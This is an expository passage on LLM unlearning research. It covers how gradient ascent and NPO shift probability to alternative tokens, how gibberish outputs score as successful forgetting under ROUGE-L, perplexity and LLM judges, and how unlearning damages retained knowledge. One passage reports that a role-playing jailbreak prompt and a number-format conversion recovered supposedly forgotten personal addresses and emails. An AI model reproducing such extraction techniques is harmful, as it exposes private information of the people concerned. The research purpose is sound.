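Both examples start from the same four probabilities in a different order, so the right-hand side is 0.46 in each. When Brussels has 0.60, every alternative passes the test. When Brussels has 0.01, Ghent passes with 0.61, while Paris (0.31) and Rome (0.10) fail.

A model fine-tuned on the forget set usually starts with the recorded token much more likely than any other, so early steps of gradient ascent raise the probability of most alternatives. The push against the recorded token doesn't weaken as that token becomes unlikely, and later steps take probability from every alternative except the leading one or few.

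Methods that shrink the gradient-ascent step do not change where the removed probability goes. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, derives the update for a loss that lowers the target's probability instead of its log probability. Under this loss, the logit of each alternative k rises in proportion to p_target × p_k. The factor p_target shrinks the whole step as the target becomes unlikely, but the likeliest alternative's logit still rises the most. NPO's weight W also slows the movement of probability towards Ghent but does not redirect it.

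*DETER* (2026) includes a truncated form of gradient ascent, which stops lowering a token's probability once it is below 1/V, the value it would have if all V tokens were equally likely. This removes the steps at which the target's probability is already near zero. But in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cut-off is 0.00002, so a target at 0.01 is still 500 times above it. The example shows that by then the leading word can already be taking probability from words other than the target.

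### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the squeezing effect and analyzed it in a classifier. The classifier converts an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features, and a final "read-out" layer converts the features into one logit per class. The analysis keeps the features fixed, trains only the read-out layer, and considers a single step of gradient ascent against one class. Under these assumptions the logits change exactly as in the Brussels example, with

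h = |η| × ‖φ(x)‖²

Here η is the learning rate and ‖φ(x)‖ is the length of the feature vector. A low learning rate can still produce a large step if the feature vector is long.

Ren and Sutherland prove that the target's probability falls and that the most likely alternative gains probability. The alternative gains because no other logit rises by more than its own, so its share cannot shrink. Their other findings are general trends without a guarantee. Unlikely classes tend to lose probability and likely ones tend to gain it. If one class already holds most of the probability, almost all the others lose some. The effect is stronger when the step is larger or the target is less likely.

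Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* why gradient ascent raises the logit of the most likely token. Training can make the target less likely by enlarging the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. Because the exponential function is steepest at the highest logit, raising that logit enlarges the sum more than raising any other by the same amount.

Ren and Sutherland checked the trends with a 50-class classifier with random features and a learning rate of 0.5. When the classes started with nearly equal probabilities of about 0.02, a step that pushed down class 42 spread its lost probability evenly over the others. They then used a model that was fairly confident in classes 5 to 11 and gave the rest little probability. When they pushed down class 11, the most likely one, its probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes hardly changed.

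Finally, they started from the same uneven distribution but pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001. Class 11 gained a great deal, and every other class lost heavily, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, perhaps because larger features made the step larger. Ren and Sutherland infer that the effect should be significant in language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens.

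### Tests on language models

Their experiments with language models used direct preference optimization (DPO), the predecessor of NPO. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and applies gradient ascent to the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how well the model already separates the two. People or other models usually wrote the rejected answers in advance, so the model being trained often gives them low probability from the start. In that respect, DPO is more like the later stages of gradient-ascent unlearning than the beginning.

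Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of many other kinds of answer, such as paraphrases, replies to different questions and scrambled words. As DPO training continued, all of these became less likely, and eventually the preferred answers that DPO was supposed to promote did too.

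To find where the missing probability went, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers, whether or not that token matched the answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, so the model had become much more certain of its top choices. These tokens do not show what the model would write on its own, because it predicted each one from the preceding words of the preferred answer, not from its own earlier choices.

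Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern when they tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for preferred answers and by 26.4 for rejected answers, but rose by 5.9 for the top choices. They also reproduced the effect in a simple classifier.

If an unlikely target causes the worst squeezing, making it more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by fine-tuning a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. Other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the top choices gained less. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's replies to those of a normally trained one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. (They left out comparisons with garbled replies.)

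The remedy worked less well for Mouiche and Bahi. In their test, preferred answers fell by 12.2 with it and 11.9 without it, although unrelated answers fell by 20.3 with it and 27.6 without it. The two teams used different models, so their results do not directly conflict, but they make the remedy look unreliable.

Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push on a rejected answer once the model assigns its tokens low probability on average. With their method, preferred answers gained 1.2 and unrelated answers lost only 1.4. This supports the idea that pushing down answers that are already unlikely causes most of the damage. However, their method also prolongs the upward push on the preferred answer, which may explain some of the result. A drawback is that the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by only 8.5, compared with 14.5 under ordinary DPO.

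### From a near alternative to a repeated word

In the Brussels example, further training would push the probability of Ghent closer to 1, and the model would then give a fluent but false birthplace. The squeezing effect at a single position can't explain why gradient ascent produces gibberish, because the probability at each position would concentrate on that position's leading alternative.

In a real model, however, all positions and prompts share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland's classifier shows how a step taken on one input x then affects another input x′:

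change in logits at x′ = change in logits at x × (φ(x) · φ(x′)) / ‖φ(x)‖²

The fraction measures how similar the two sets of features are. Over the five steps in the example, Ghent's logit rises by about 3.2. At a prompt about a different author, with a similarity of one half, it would rise by about 1.6, making Ghent nearly five times as likely relative to a word whose logit had not moved. That author's birthplace might not be in the forget set.

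Unlearning applies gradient-ascent steps to every token of every answer in the forget set. A word that is a likely alternative at many positions receives many small increases in probability, and these add up across the model. If the word becomes the top choice even right after itself, the model will repeat it. The context is then similar to what it was one word earlier, so the repetition can continue.

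Ren studied this accumulation in a small model with 16 tokens that predicted each token only from the previous one. Training on random sequences with ordinary upward pushes made the predictions flatter. When Ren added an equal number of downward pushes on other random sequences, the predictions became more peaked in every context. The squeezing would have cancelled out if both pushes had acted in the same context, but two different sequences rarely share a context at the same step.

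Ren links the result to the repetitive text that language models can produce after DPO. In one of Ren's examples, the text repeats a thank-you to the user for "using me" over and over. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) describes a related feedback loop. Its method trains the model towards target probabilities derived from the model's own predictions. When the researchers recalculated the targets during training, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. They avoided this by calculating the targets once from the original model.

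The two stages also appear in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, where Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU's 10% task. Before unlearning, they sampled alternative answers to the forget-set questions and sorted them by probability. The most likely alternatives, often paraphrases of the recorded answer, gained probability at first and lost it later. By the end, the model answered a question about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents (a mechanic and a florist) by repeating "always" hundreds of times.

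Li and colleagues conjecture that the squeezing effect causes the early gains, but they attribute the later collapse to GA's overly aggressive updates. The explanations are compatible. Updates that never weaken explain how far training goes, while squeezing and shared weights could explain why the output narrows to one word. It is less clear why that word is "always", which isn't an obvious alternative to "mechanic" or "florist". The most likely word can change during training, as Ren observed in the 16-token model, so the word that ends up on top need not have been likely at the start.

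Similarity between the model's internal representations of answers can also override the rule that the most likely alternative gains the most probability. In DPO experiments, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that probability can move from a preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning. The paper traces this to training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs prevented the damage. This similarity can change during training, because training a language model alters its features as well as its read-out layer. Ren and Sutherland concede that treating the similarity as fixed may be too strong an assumption for language models, but they consider it reasonable to assume that it changes slowly.

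The Brussels example also covers only one word of an answer. During unlearning, the model predicts each token from the preceding words in the forget-set text, but when it answers a user, it continues from its own words. Once it has written "Ghent", the context may appear nowhere in the forget set, and the one-step rule does not predict what comes next.

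## How broken text can score as successful forgetting

A model that answers every question with one repeated word cannot state the facts it was supposed to forget, so a test that checks only for those facts will give it a perfect score. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Asked how fans could reach a writer named Priya Gupta, the original model gave her email and home addresses. After gradient ascent, it wrote "at" 128 times.

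### Word overlap and answer probability

This output scores close to zero on ROUGE-L recall because the only word it can share with the recorded answer is "at". The GA models that Xu and colleagues tested on TOFU's 10% task scored 0.00, while the retrained model scored 0.41. That gap should be a warning, but researchers usually treat such a low score as a success. *Confess What You Know* (2026) counts both lower ROUGE-L and lower answer probability on the forget set as better forgetting, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still uses ROUGE-L to measure how much of a forgotten answer remains.

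Answer probability has the same weakness. Gradient ascent lowers it directly, so a low value confirms only that the training did what its loss required. If the probability of "Brussels" falls to 0.001, the rest may have gone to "Ghent", to a refusal or to a repeated "at", and the score is the same in each case. (The model that ended up repeating "always" also scored zero on three measures of leaked knowledge.)

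ROUGE-L is unreliable for fluent answers too, as the makeup artist answer showed and *Revisiting the Past* (2025) confirms with other examples from TOFU. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 queries and found poor agreement. It replaced the score with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. Its verdicts matched the human ones almost perfectly. But this judge does not expose gibberish, because it marks "at at at" as incorrect, which counts as forgetting.

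### Why repeated words have excellent perplexity

Perplexity looks like a natural way to check that a model still writes properly. When researchers measure it on ordinary text written by people, gradient ascent can raise it enormously, as the Harry Potter experiments showed. Many unlearning studies, however, measure it on the model's own answers. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) gives the formula for an answer of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ, to a question x:

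perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)), summed over the n tokens

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote (the nth root of the product of n probabilities). A model that gives its own tokens high probabilities therefore gets a low perplexity, whatever the text says.

The "at" answer has a perplexity of 1.22, which means an average probability of about 0.82 per token, because another "at" is easy to predict after a run of them. Xu and colleagues' own method answered the same question with a fluent suggestion that fans try the usual communication channels. That reply had a perplexity of 46.74, or about 0.02 per token, because the model could have worded it in many other ways. The squeezing effect makes the problem worse because perplexity approaches 1, its best possible value, as training concentrates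 probability on one repeated token.

### The ReLearn experiments

Xu and colleagues wanted to show how misleading such scores could be. They used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model from Google, on TOFU's 10% task and the privacy portion of KnowUnDo. KnowUnDo's privacy portion contains question-answer pairs about personal information, which GPT-4 wrote to imitate realistic cases. On KnowUnDo, they tested the unlearned models on a separate set of questions.

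The researchers compared their method with eight versions of gradient-based unlearning, which combined GA or NPO with a cross-entropy or KL retain term, with and without SURE. SURE updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. The researchers tried four learning rates and reported results for the one with the best balance of scores, so a badly chosen learning rate alone does not explain the poor results.

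They also introduced three scores. The first two depend on key entities, such as names, places and dates, that another language model extracts from the recorded answer. E is the share of these entities that also appear in the model's output. A separate classifier checks whether the output and the recorded answer contradict each other.

- The Knowledge Forgetting Rate is the share of answers with E below 0.3 or a contradiction.
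- The Knowledge Retention Rate is the share of answers with E above 0.3 and no contradiction.

The third, the Linguistic Score, combines perplexity with two vocabulary measures that researchers have used to study the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o also rated each answer's fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama 2 on KnowUnDo, without SURE. All columns except the last are for the forget set.

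| Method | ROUGE-L | Forgetting rate | Perplexity | Linguistic Score | Fluency | Retention rate (retain set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.02 | 8.60 | 0.15 | 4.90 | 0.98 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| GA + KL | 0.02 | 1.00 | 43.71 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.46 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| NPO + KL | 0.24 | 0.82 | 27.08 | 0.09 | 4.65 | 0.35 |
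| ReLearn | 0.30 | 0.88 | 13.23 | 0.13 | 4.94 | 0.74 |

GA with a cross-entropy term had almost the lowest possible fluency and retained only 6% of what it should have kept, yet it would be the best method in the table if judged by ROUGE-L, forgetting rate and perplexity alone. GA with a KL term produced text that was nearly as bad but had a perplexity of 43.71. Gibberish can have lower or higher perplexity than fluent text, so no perplexity threshold would separate the two.

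NPO with a KL term is an exception because its answers were mostly readable, though it still lost about two-thirds of the retained knowledge. Xu and colleagues left this version out of their follow-up tests and used the cross-entropy versions with SURE. Those versions wrote gibberish, so the tests understate how well NPO can perform.

### Testing the new scores

The forgetting rate improves on ROUGE-L in one respect, since it doesn't penalize a wrong answer for sharing ordinary words with the right one. But it gives gibberish a full score. The string of "at"s contains no entities, so E is 0 and the answer counts as forgotten.

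The retention rate reflects the collapse shown in the table only because the damage had spread to the retain set. It could fail to reflect gibberish confined to answers to forget-set questions. After unlearning with NPO and a cross-entropy term, Gemma scored 1.85 for fluency on the forget set but 4.88 on the retain set.

The Linguistic Score is meant to fill this gap. It is the harmonic mean of three transformed measures, and the formula simplifies to

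Linguistic Score = 3 / (3 + P + B + 1/H)

where P is perplexity, B is Brunet's index and H is Honoré's statistic. H is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so 1/H has almost no effect, and the score depends on the sum of P and B. Brunet's index for a text of N words, V of them distinct, is

B = N^(V^−0.165)

Ordinary answers in the study have a B of around 6 to 8. One word repeated 128 times has a B of 128, because V is 1. For the question about Priya Gupta, the score is therefore about 0.16 for the original answer, 0.05 for ReLearn's and 0.02 for the repeated "at". These scores put the answers in the right order, but ReLearn's fluent answer scores closer to the gibberish than to the original because its perplexity is high.

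On other models and data, the Linguistic Score ranks the methods in the wrong order. On Gemma, GA with a KL term had a fluency of 1.04 and a Linguistic Score of 0.13, while ReLearn scored only 0.08 despite a fluency of 4.87. Given the GA model's perplexity of 12.34, its average B must have been about 8. A word repeated eight times has a B of exactly 8, so the index may miss short gibberish.

On TOFU, NPO with a KL term had a fluency of 3.76, but its Linguistic Score was about two billionths, far below the 0.02 that GA's gibberish received, because its average perplexity was over a billion. Choosing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 32,000, so a few extreme answers or a numerical fault probably dominated the average.

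GPT-4o's fluency ratings were more dependable, and three volunteers gave similar ones without knowing which model had written each answer. The volunteers rated GA's fluency at 1.02 and ReLearn's at 4.90. But they also gave GA 4.94 out of 5 for forgetting, compared with 4.30 for ReLearn. People rating forgetting alone will give gibberish high scores too, because it does avoid the sensitive information.

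Standard ability tests showed little of the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the GA model scored 44.2%, compared with 45.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 18.6%, compared with 19.0% for the original. The damage seems to have been concentrated on questions that resembled the forget set.

### What the gibberish hid

Two further tests suggest that some of the facts were still in the models. In one, Xu and colleagues converted the parameters from float16 to bfloat16, a number format that takes up the same space but keeps fewer digits. The forgetting rate fell by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO. When the GA model had to complete a sentence about where Sven Eriksson lives, it wrote "at" 128 times before the conversion and his correct street address in Stockholm after it. The rounding had apparently undone some of the small parameter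 changes that kept the address from appearing.

In the other test, a role-playing prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions reduced the forgetting rate by 5.0% for GA and 9.1% for NPO. The NPO model had also been writing "at", but after this prompt it gave Priya Gupta's email address.

To find the source of the broken text, Xu and colleagues listed the five most likely next tokens in each model. They describe the pattern as a "probability seesaw effect". The original Llama 2 had several strong candidates. In the NPO model, training suppressed the first and the second became the top choice, which could also lead to a sensitive answer. In the GA model, training suppressed the other leading candidates too, leaving probability on apparently random tokens. Gemma began with a single dominant candidate, and suppressing it spread probability more evenly over random tokens without a strong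 second choice taking over first.

The rise of the second candidate in Llama 2 fits the squeezing effect. Its later fall may instead come from updates at other positions and prompts, but comparing finished models cannot confirm this. Gemma's more even spread also fits this effect, at least for the early steps, if the alternatives started out almost equal.

This difference may help explain why perplexity was so far apart in the two models. With a cross-entropy retain term, GA left both models with a fluency close to 1 on KnowUnDo, but Llama 2's perplexity was 1.33 and Gemma's was over a million.

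The researchers also examined what Llama 2 would predict at each layer, the stages of computation between the question and the next token. For a question about Carlos Rivera's mailing address, the NPO model's intermediate predictions included "address" before the 20th layer and became repeated "at"s after it. The model still seemed to represent the topic of the question but could not turn it into an answer.

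### Training on vague answers

ReLearn avoids gradient ascent and instead trains the model on replacement answers. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, first rewrites each forget-set question in four ways: with different wording, with added context, with typing errors, and from another logical angle. It then writes a vague answer to each version. For a question about Isabella Marquez's email address, the replacement answer is that people can reach her through an electronic messaging system. DeepSeek-V3 also checks each new answer for private information and rewrites any that contain it.

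The developer turns some of the answers into sentence-completion exercises and adds an equal amount of general question-answer data, so that the model does not become vague about everything. Training then minimizes the sum of three terms:

ReLearn loss = cross-entropy on the new answers and general data + cross-entropy on the retain set + KL term on the retain set

Every loss term rewards the model for producing particular text, so none can fall without limit. On KnowUnDo, the work took about four hours on one graphics processor, including generating the data with DeepSeek-V3, which used 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens and cost about $0.42. That is cheap for a small forget set, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that having to generate data may make the method hard to scale.

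On TOFU, ReLearn had a forgetting rate of 0.81, a retention rate of 0.98 and a fluency of 4.76. On KnowUnDo, its retention rate was the best of any method but well below the original model's. In the two robustness tests, the forgetting rate rose by 1.4% after the change of number format and by 6.9% under the role-playing prompt. Xu and colleagues also applied ReLearn to a model that NPO had damaged. The model's language improved considerably, but it retained less knowledge than a model trained with ReLearn from the start.

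The relevance scores need some caution because the instructions to GPT-4o described a good answer as one that acknowledges the question's themes without necessarily being precise, which is very close to what ReLearn trains the model to write. ReLearn's vague answers can also keep part of the original content. Before unlearning, the model credited the invented author Elvin Mammadov with enriching fiction through, among other things, Azerbaijani culture. Afterwards, it credited "the individual in question" with enriching fiction through a blend of cultural perspectives.

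### A judge for gibberish

If a forgetting score cannot detect gibberish, a separate test is needed. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to label every answer to a forget-set question as containing gibberish or not.

The instructions define gibberish to include random characters, repetitive loops, grammatical nonsense, confused mixtures of languages, and text that starts well and trails off. A correct answer surrounded by nonsense also counts. Refusals, vague answers and confident falsehoods do not count if they are coherent. The judge is given the correct answer for context but is told not to use it to assess correctness.

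This study used real facts about four topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. Three models were trained to forget the topics one after another. Under a second set of instructions, the judge checked whether each answer revealed the fact and counted gibberish as revealing nothing. The table compares the two results. JensUn, the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer "No idea". Its successor, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse in a full sentence.

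| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: gibberish | Facts revealed | Ministral 3 3B: gibberish | Facts revealed | Qwen3.5 9B: gibberish | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 95% | 0.2% | 88% | 0.7% | 89% |
| Gradient difference | 84.1% | 38% | 94.1% | 6% | 30.2% | 61% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 29% | 12.8% | 36% | 30.2% | 5% |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 14% | 73.2% | 4% | 91.9% | 2% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 3% | 0.0% | 3% | 0.0% | 3% |

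The two percentages in a pair can add up to more than 100 because the gibberish rate is an average over all answers, while a fact counts as revealed if the model gives it in response to even one of its many question wordings. After unlearning with gradient difference, Llama could therefore write gibberish 84% of the time and still reveal 38% of the facts.

Without the gibberish column, gradient difference would look very successful on Ministral, where it reduced the share of revealed facts from 88% to 6%. The MMLU score would not have revealed the problem, since it went from 65.3 to 65.6. Methods other than gradient ascent can also produce broken text. JensUn's models often began the phrase "No idea" and continued with "NoNoNo". The yes-or-no judge that replaced ROUGE-L in *Unlearning That Lasts* would count this as a forgotten fact.

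To check the gibberish verdicts, Peleg and colleagues asked 14 people to classify answers from the Llama models. The judge's verdicts differed from theirs in only 4 of 278 cases. When three people rated the same answer, they were unanimous about 96% of the time. This task may not require a language model. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses a small classifier that sorts text into clean writing, mild gibberish, word salad and noise, with a reported accuracy of 97%.

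### What an LLM judge can establish

Verdicts are less consistent on finer judgments than on gibberish. Peleg and colleagues also had their judge compare pairs of answers to everyday requests, one from the original model and one from the unlearned model. When they swapped the order of the answers, the verdict changed in 55% of the cases in which the judge had not called a tie both times. They therefore counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. People also found the comparison difficult, and all the raters agreed on only 54% of the ordinary questions.

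Partial disclosure is also hard to judge. The judge in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) flags gibberish separately but still grades any facts in the broken text as fully disclosed, partly disclosed or absent. It matched a human rater on 82% of 192 facts, with a kappa of 0.64 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). For full disclosure, kappa was 0.86, so the disagreements were mostly about whether an answer partly disclosed a fact.

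Disagreement among several judges can reveal an unclear criterion. In *GRACE* (2026), three language models agreed strongly on five of the six qualities they rated but only weakly on "deviation quality", with an agreement score of 0.45 out of 1. Even strong agreement doesn't prove the ratings are accurate, because the models may share the same mistakes.

Even a judge that reliably detects gibberish doesn't check whether an answer is relevant. When Peleg and colleagues asked a model trained with gradient difference which launch pad Challenger had used, its answer began, "Space is not the only frontier where space and time are relative." A judge of coherence could reasonably accept that sentence, although it does not answer the question. Fabricated answers also pass, because the judge is designed to test only coherence, and they can raise the forget quality score as well.

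An LLM judge is also given only the answers. It could correctly classify the GA model's 128 repetitions of "at" as gibberish that disclosed nothing, but it couldn't detect from them that changing the number format would make the model output Sven Eriksson's address again.

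## Damage to answers outside the forget set

Xu and colleagues showed that gradient ascent can destroy most of a model's knowledge of the retain set while hardly changing its MMLU score. Forgetting one answer can harm another because the two depend on the same parameters, contain the same ordinary words, or support the same general rule.

### Shared weights

Suppose we train a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model could lose the fact about France, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital" or the habit of writing a noun after "is". *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post based on hundreds of small unlearning experiments, measured this spillover. When a model unlearned "Paris", it also unlearned "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect tended to be slightly stronger for countries closer to France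 and was very weak in languages with other alphabets.

"Paris" did not become less likely as a wrong answer to the question about Italy. The opposite would happen in Ren and Sutherland's classifier, which trains only the last layer. There, a step against "Paris" at one prompt would lower the probability of "Paris" at similar prompts and leave that of "Rome" almost unchanged. The damage is therefore probably in earlier layers, which interpret the question. The researchers suspect that the model mostly forgets how to interpret the English word "capital" in this context.

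### Ordinary words in the forget set

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in an answer in the forget set. In the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, only "civil engineer" and "unemployed" are private, while words such as "father", "is" and "her" also occur in many answers that the model should keep. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* argues that unlearning methods lose so much utility because they suppress these "general words" along with the "unwanted words".

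The paper's first test gave this idea only limited support. On TOFU's 5% task, NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When the researchers had ChatGPT pick out the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those, utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.20. The prediction loss on the general words also rose, even though training no longer targeted them.

Leaving the general words alone was therefore not enough, so the researchers added a preservation loss, which trains the model on the general words in the forget-set answers with ordinary cross-entropy. Utility then fell much more slowly, at a similar forget quality. The model still drifted far from the original on both the forget set and the retain set. The researchers blamed NPO's habit of making a word less likely partly by raising the logits of others, and replaced it with a loss on the unwanted words' own logits:

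logit loss = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(−β × d))

Here d is the average amount by which those logits have fallen since the start of training. The loss approaches zero as d grows, so its gradient shrinks, and it acts directly only on those logits. Combined with the preservation loss, this method kept most of the model's utility while forgetting about as well as NPO did. But the lost probability still goes mainly to the leading alternative, so this method could also leave the model with a false birthplace.

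The method depends on labelling the words correctly. The researchers used DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, as an alternative to ChatGPT for this step. They hid each word of an answer in turn and labelled it general if DistilBERT predicted it correctly. This could mislabel private facts that are easy to predict. If DistilBERT predicted "Paris" as a French author's birthplace, the preservation loss would reinforce a fact the author wanted removed.

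### When both sets support the same rule

Even perfect labels would not solve a more basic problem, which Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, describe as statistical dependence between the two sets. They begin with a forget set chosen at random from the training data. A retrained model has never seen these examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any other new examples. For a forget set of n examples, they prove that

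P(|test accuracy − forget-set accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

If an image classifier recognizes 90% of new photographs, a version retrained without some of its training photographs should still recognize about 90% of the ones removed. With 1,000 removed photographs, the chance that the two rates differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent lowers the classifier's accuracy on the removed photographs, which takes it further from the retrained version and may damage its ability to recognize anything similar.

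A language model retrained without the forget set can't work out facts such as what an invented author's parents did for a living. But it can still reproduce much of the wording of the answers, so training that pushes ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, to zero on the forget set is likely to damage language patterns the model uses in other answers.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues next show that the dependence can send training in the wrong direction even when the forget set is not random. Their model is a logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2) × w² on each weight w, and they replace the logistic loss with an exponential one to make it easier to solve. They also assume that the examples fall into groups that share no features with one another. Under these assumptions, the weight of a feature that always points to the correct label settles where

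w × exp(w) = s / λ

In ordinary training, s is the share of the examples that contain the feature. With gradient ascent and a retain term, s is the share in the retain set minus the share in the forget set. Suppose there are 1,000 retain examples and 100 forget examples, and the feature occurs in 500 of the former and 25 of the latter. With λ = 0.1, the weights are:

| Model | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
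| Original | 525/1,100 = 0.477 | 1.30 |
| Retrained | 500/1,000 = 0.500 | 1.33 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 500/1,000 − 25/100 = 0.250 | 0.96 |

Retraining raises the feature's weight slightly because the feature is more common in the retain set than in the forget set. Gradient ascent lowers it, because every forget example that contains the feature counts as evidence against a rule that the retain set supports. From the first step, the weight moves away from its retrained value, so early stopping cannot help, and leaving the model unchanged would give a better result.

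A smaller weight on the ascent term would reduce the problem. In this example, the update goes in the right direction if the weight is below about 0.09, but a weight of zero gives exactly the retrained model. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) uses the same setup, with retraining at zero and active ascent at any positive weight. Zero is less attractive for a large language model, because a short round of training on the retain set may leave the unwanted facts in place.

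Further training on the retain set does not always repair the harm. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this with a two-parameter classifier and 14 examples, four of which sit at the same position. The developer wants the classifier to forget two of those four. Retraining on the remaining 12 examples leaves the decision boundary almost where it was and misclassifies one of them. Under gradient ascent, the two forgotten examples cancel the two retained examples at the same position. The boundary moves to fit the other 10 and misclassifies both of those retained examples. This solution is a local minimum, so fine-tuning on the retain set may not get the classifier out of it.

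They also tested real image classifiers trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each setting, they compared 100 unlearned classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the classifier or broke it, with or without training on the retain set. On a forget set of highly influential photographs, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On the forget set with the best results, some runs with retain-set training improved forgetting without breaking the classifier, but removing 0.2% of the data this way took about 25% of the computation needed for retraining. When they removed only ten random photographs, some runs of plain gradient ascent appeared to succeed, but a developer would have needed to know the right learning rate and stopping time in advance.

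None of these experiments used a language model, so they do not measure how much of the damage there comes from statistical dependence.

### Searching for knowledge holes

To find damage in language models that standard tests miss, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions designed to expose it. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

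- It is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The information in the forget set does not answer it.

The last condition excludes intended losses. For example, a question about making a bomb is not a hole if the developer wanted the model to forget the answer.

Ko and colleagues used 50 harmful question-answer pairs about topics such as weapons and drug abuse as the forget set for three of their four methods. They took four keywords from each pair and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword. For instance, the keyword "mix", taken from a harmful answer about mixing two chemicals, might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. This gave 200 questions, written without reference to any unlearned model.

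To search more widely, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write questions that an unlearned model would fail. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. A valid question earned the full ten points if the unlearned model replied with gibberish and fewer if the reply was better, while an invalid question earned none. Bonuses for variety discouraged the question-writing model from repeating one successful question. The researchers collected every question that earned ten points during training.

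Ko and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove invalid questions and any whose answers the forget set might support. This left 161 of the 200 keyword questions and, for gradient ascent with a KL retain term, 1,678 of the 1,938 questions from the search. They cut those 1,678 to 350 to remove near-duplicates.

They tested that method, NPO with a cross-entropy retain term, and Yao and colleagues' method, which adds random replies. They applied all three to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained until a classifier found no harmful answers to the forget-set questions. The fourth method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activations on unwanted text rather than using gradient ascent. They tested it on Zephyr 7B with a forget set of biology papers, which left 105 keyword questions and 75 from the search.

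A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10. The middle columns show how often an unlearned model's answer got a 1, which usually meant it was incomplete or gibberish. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions graded on the same scale.

| Method | Keyword questions graded 1 | Searched questions graded 1 | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.535, 0.516 | 6.70, 5.49 |
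| Yao and colleagues' method | 38.5% | 89.4% | 0.535, 0.512 | 6.70, 5.08 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 31.7% | 82.3% | 0.535, 0.536 | 6.70, 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 0.585, 0.574 | 7.26, 6.96 |

The original models had no scores of 1 on the keyword questions and averaged above 7. Gradient ascent with a KL term therefore ruined about 121 of 161 answers but lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose for the three gradient-based methods, probably because their retain set consisted of TruthfulQA questions. MT-Bench, which requires written answers, showed more of the damage than the multiple-choice tests, but it ranked the methods differently. Yao and colleagues' method lost the most on MT-Bench, and Ko and colleagues attribute this to its random replies.

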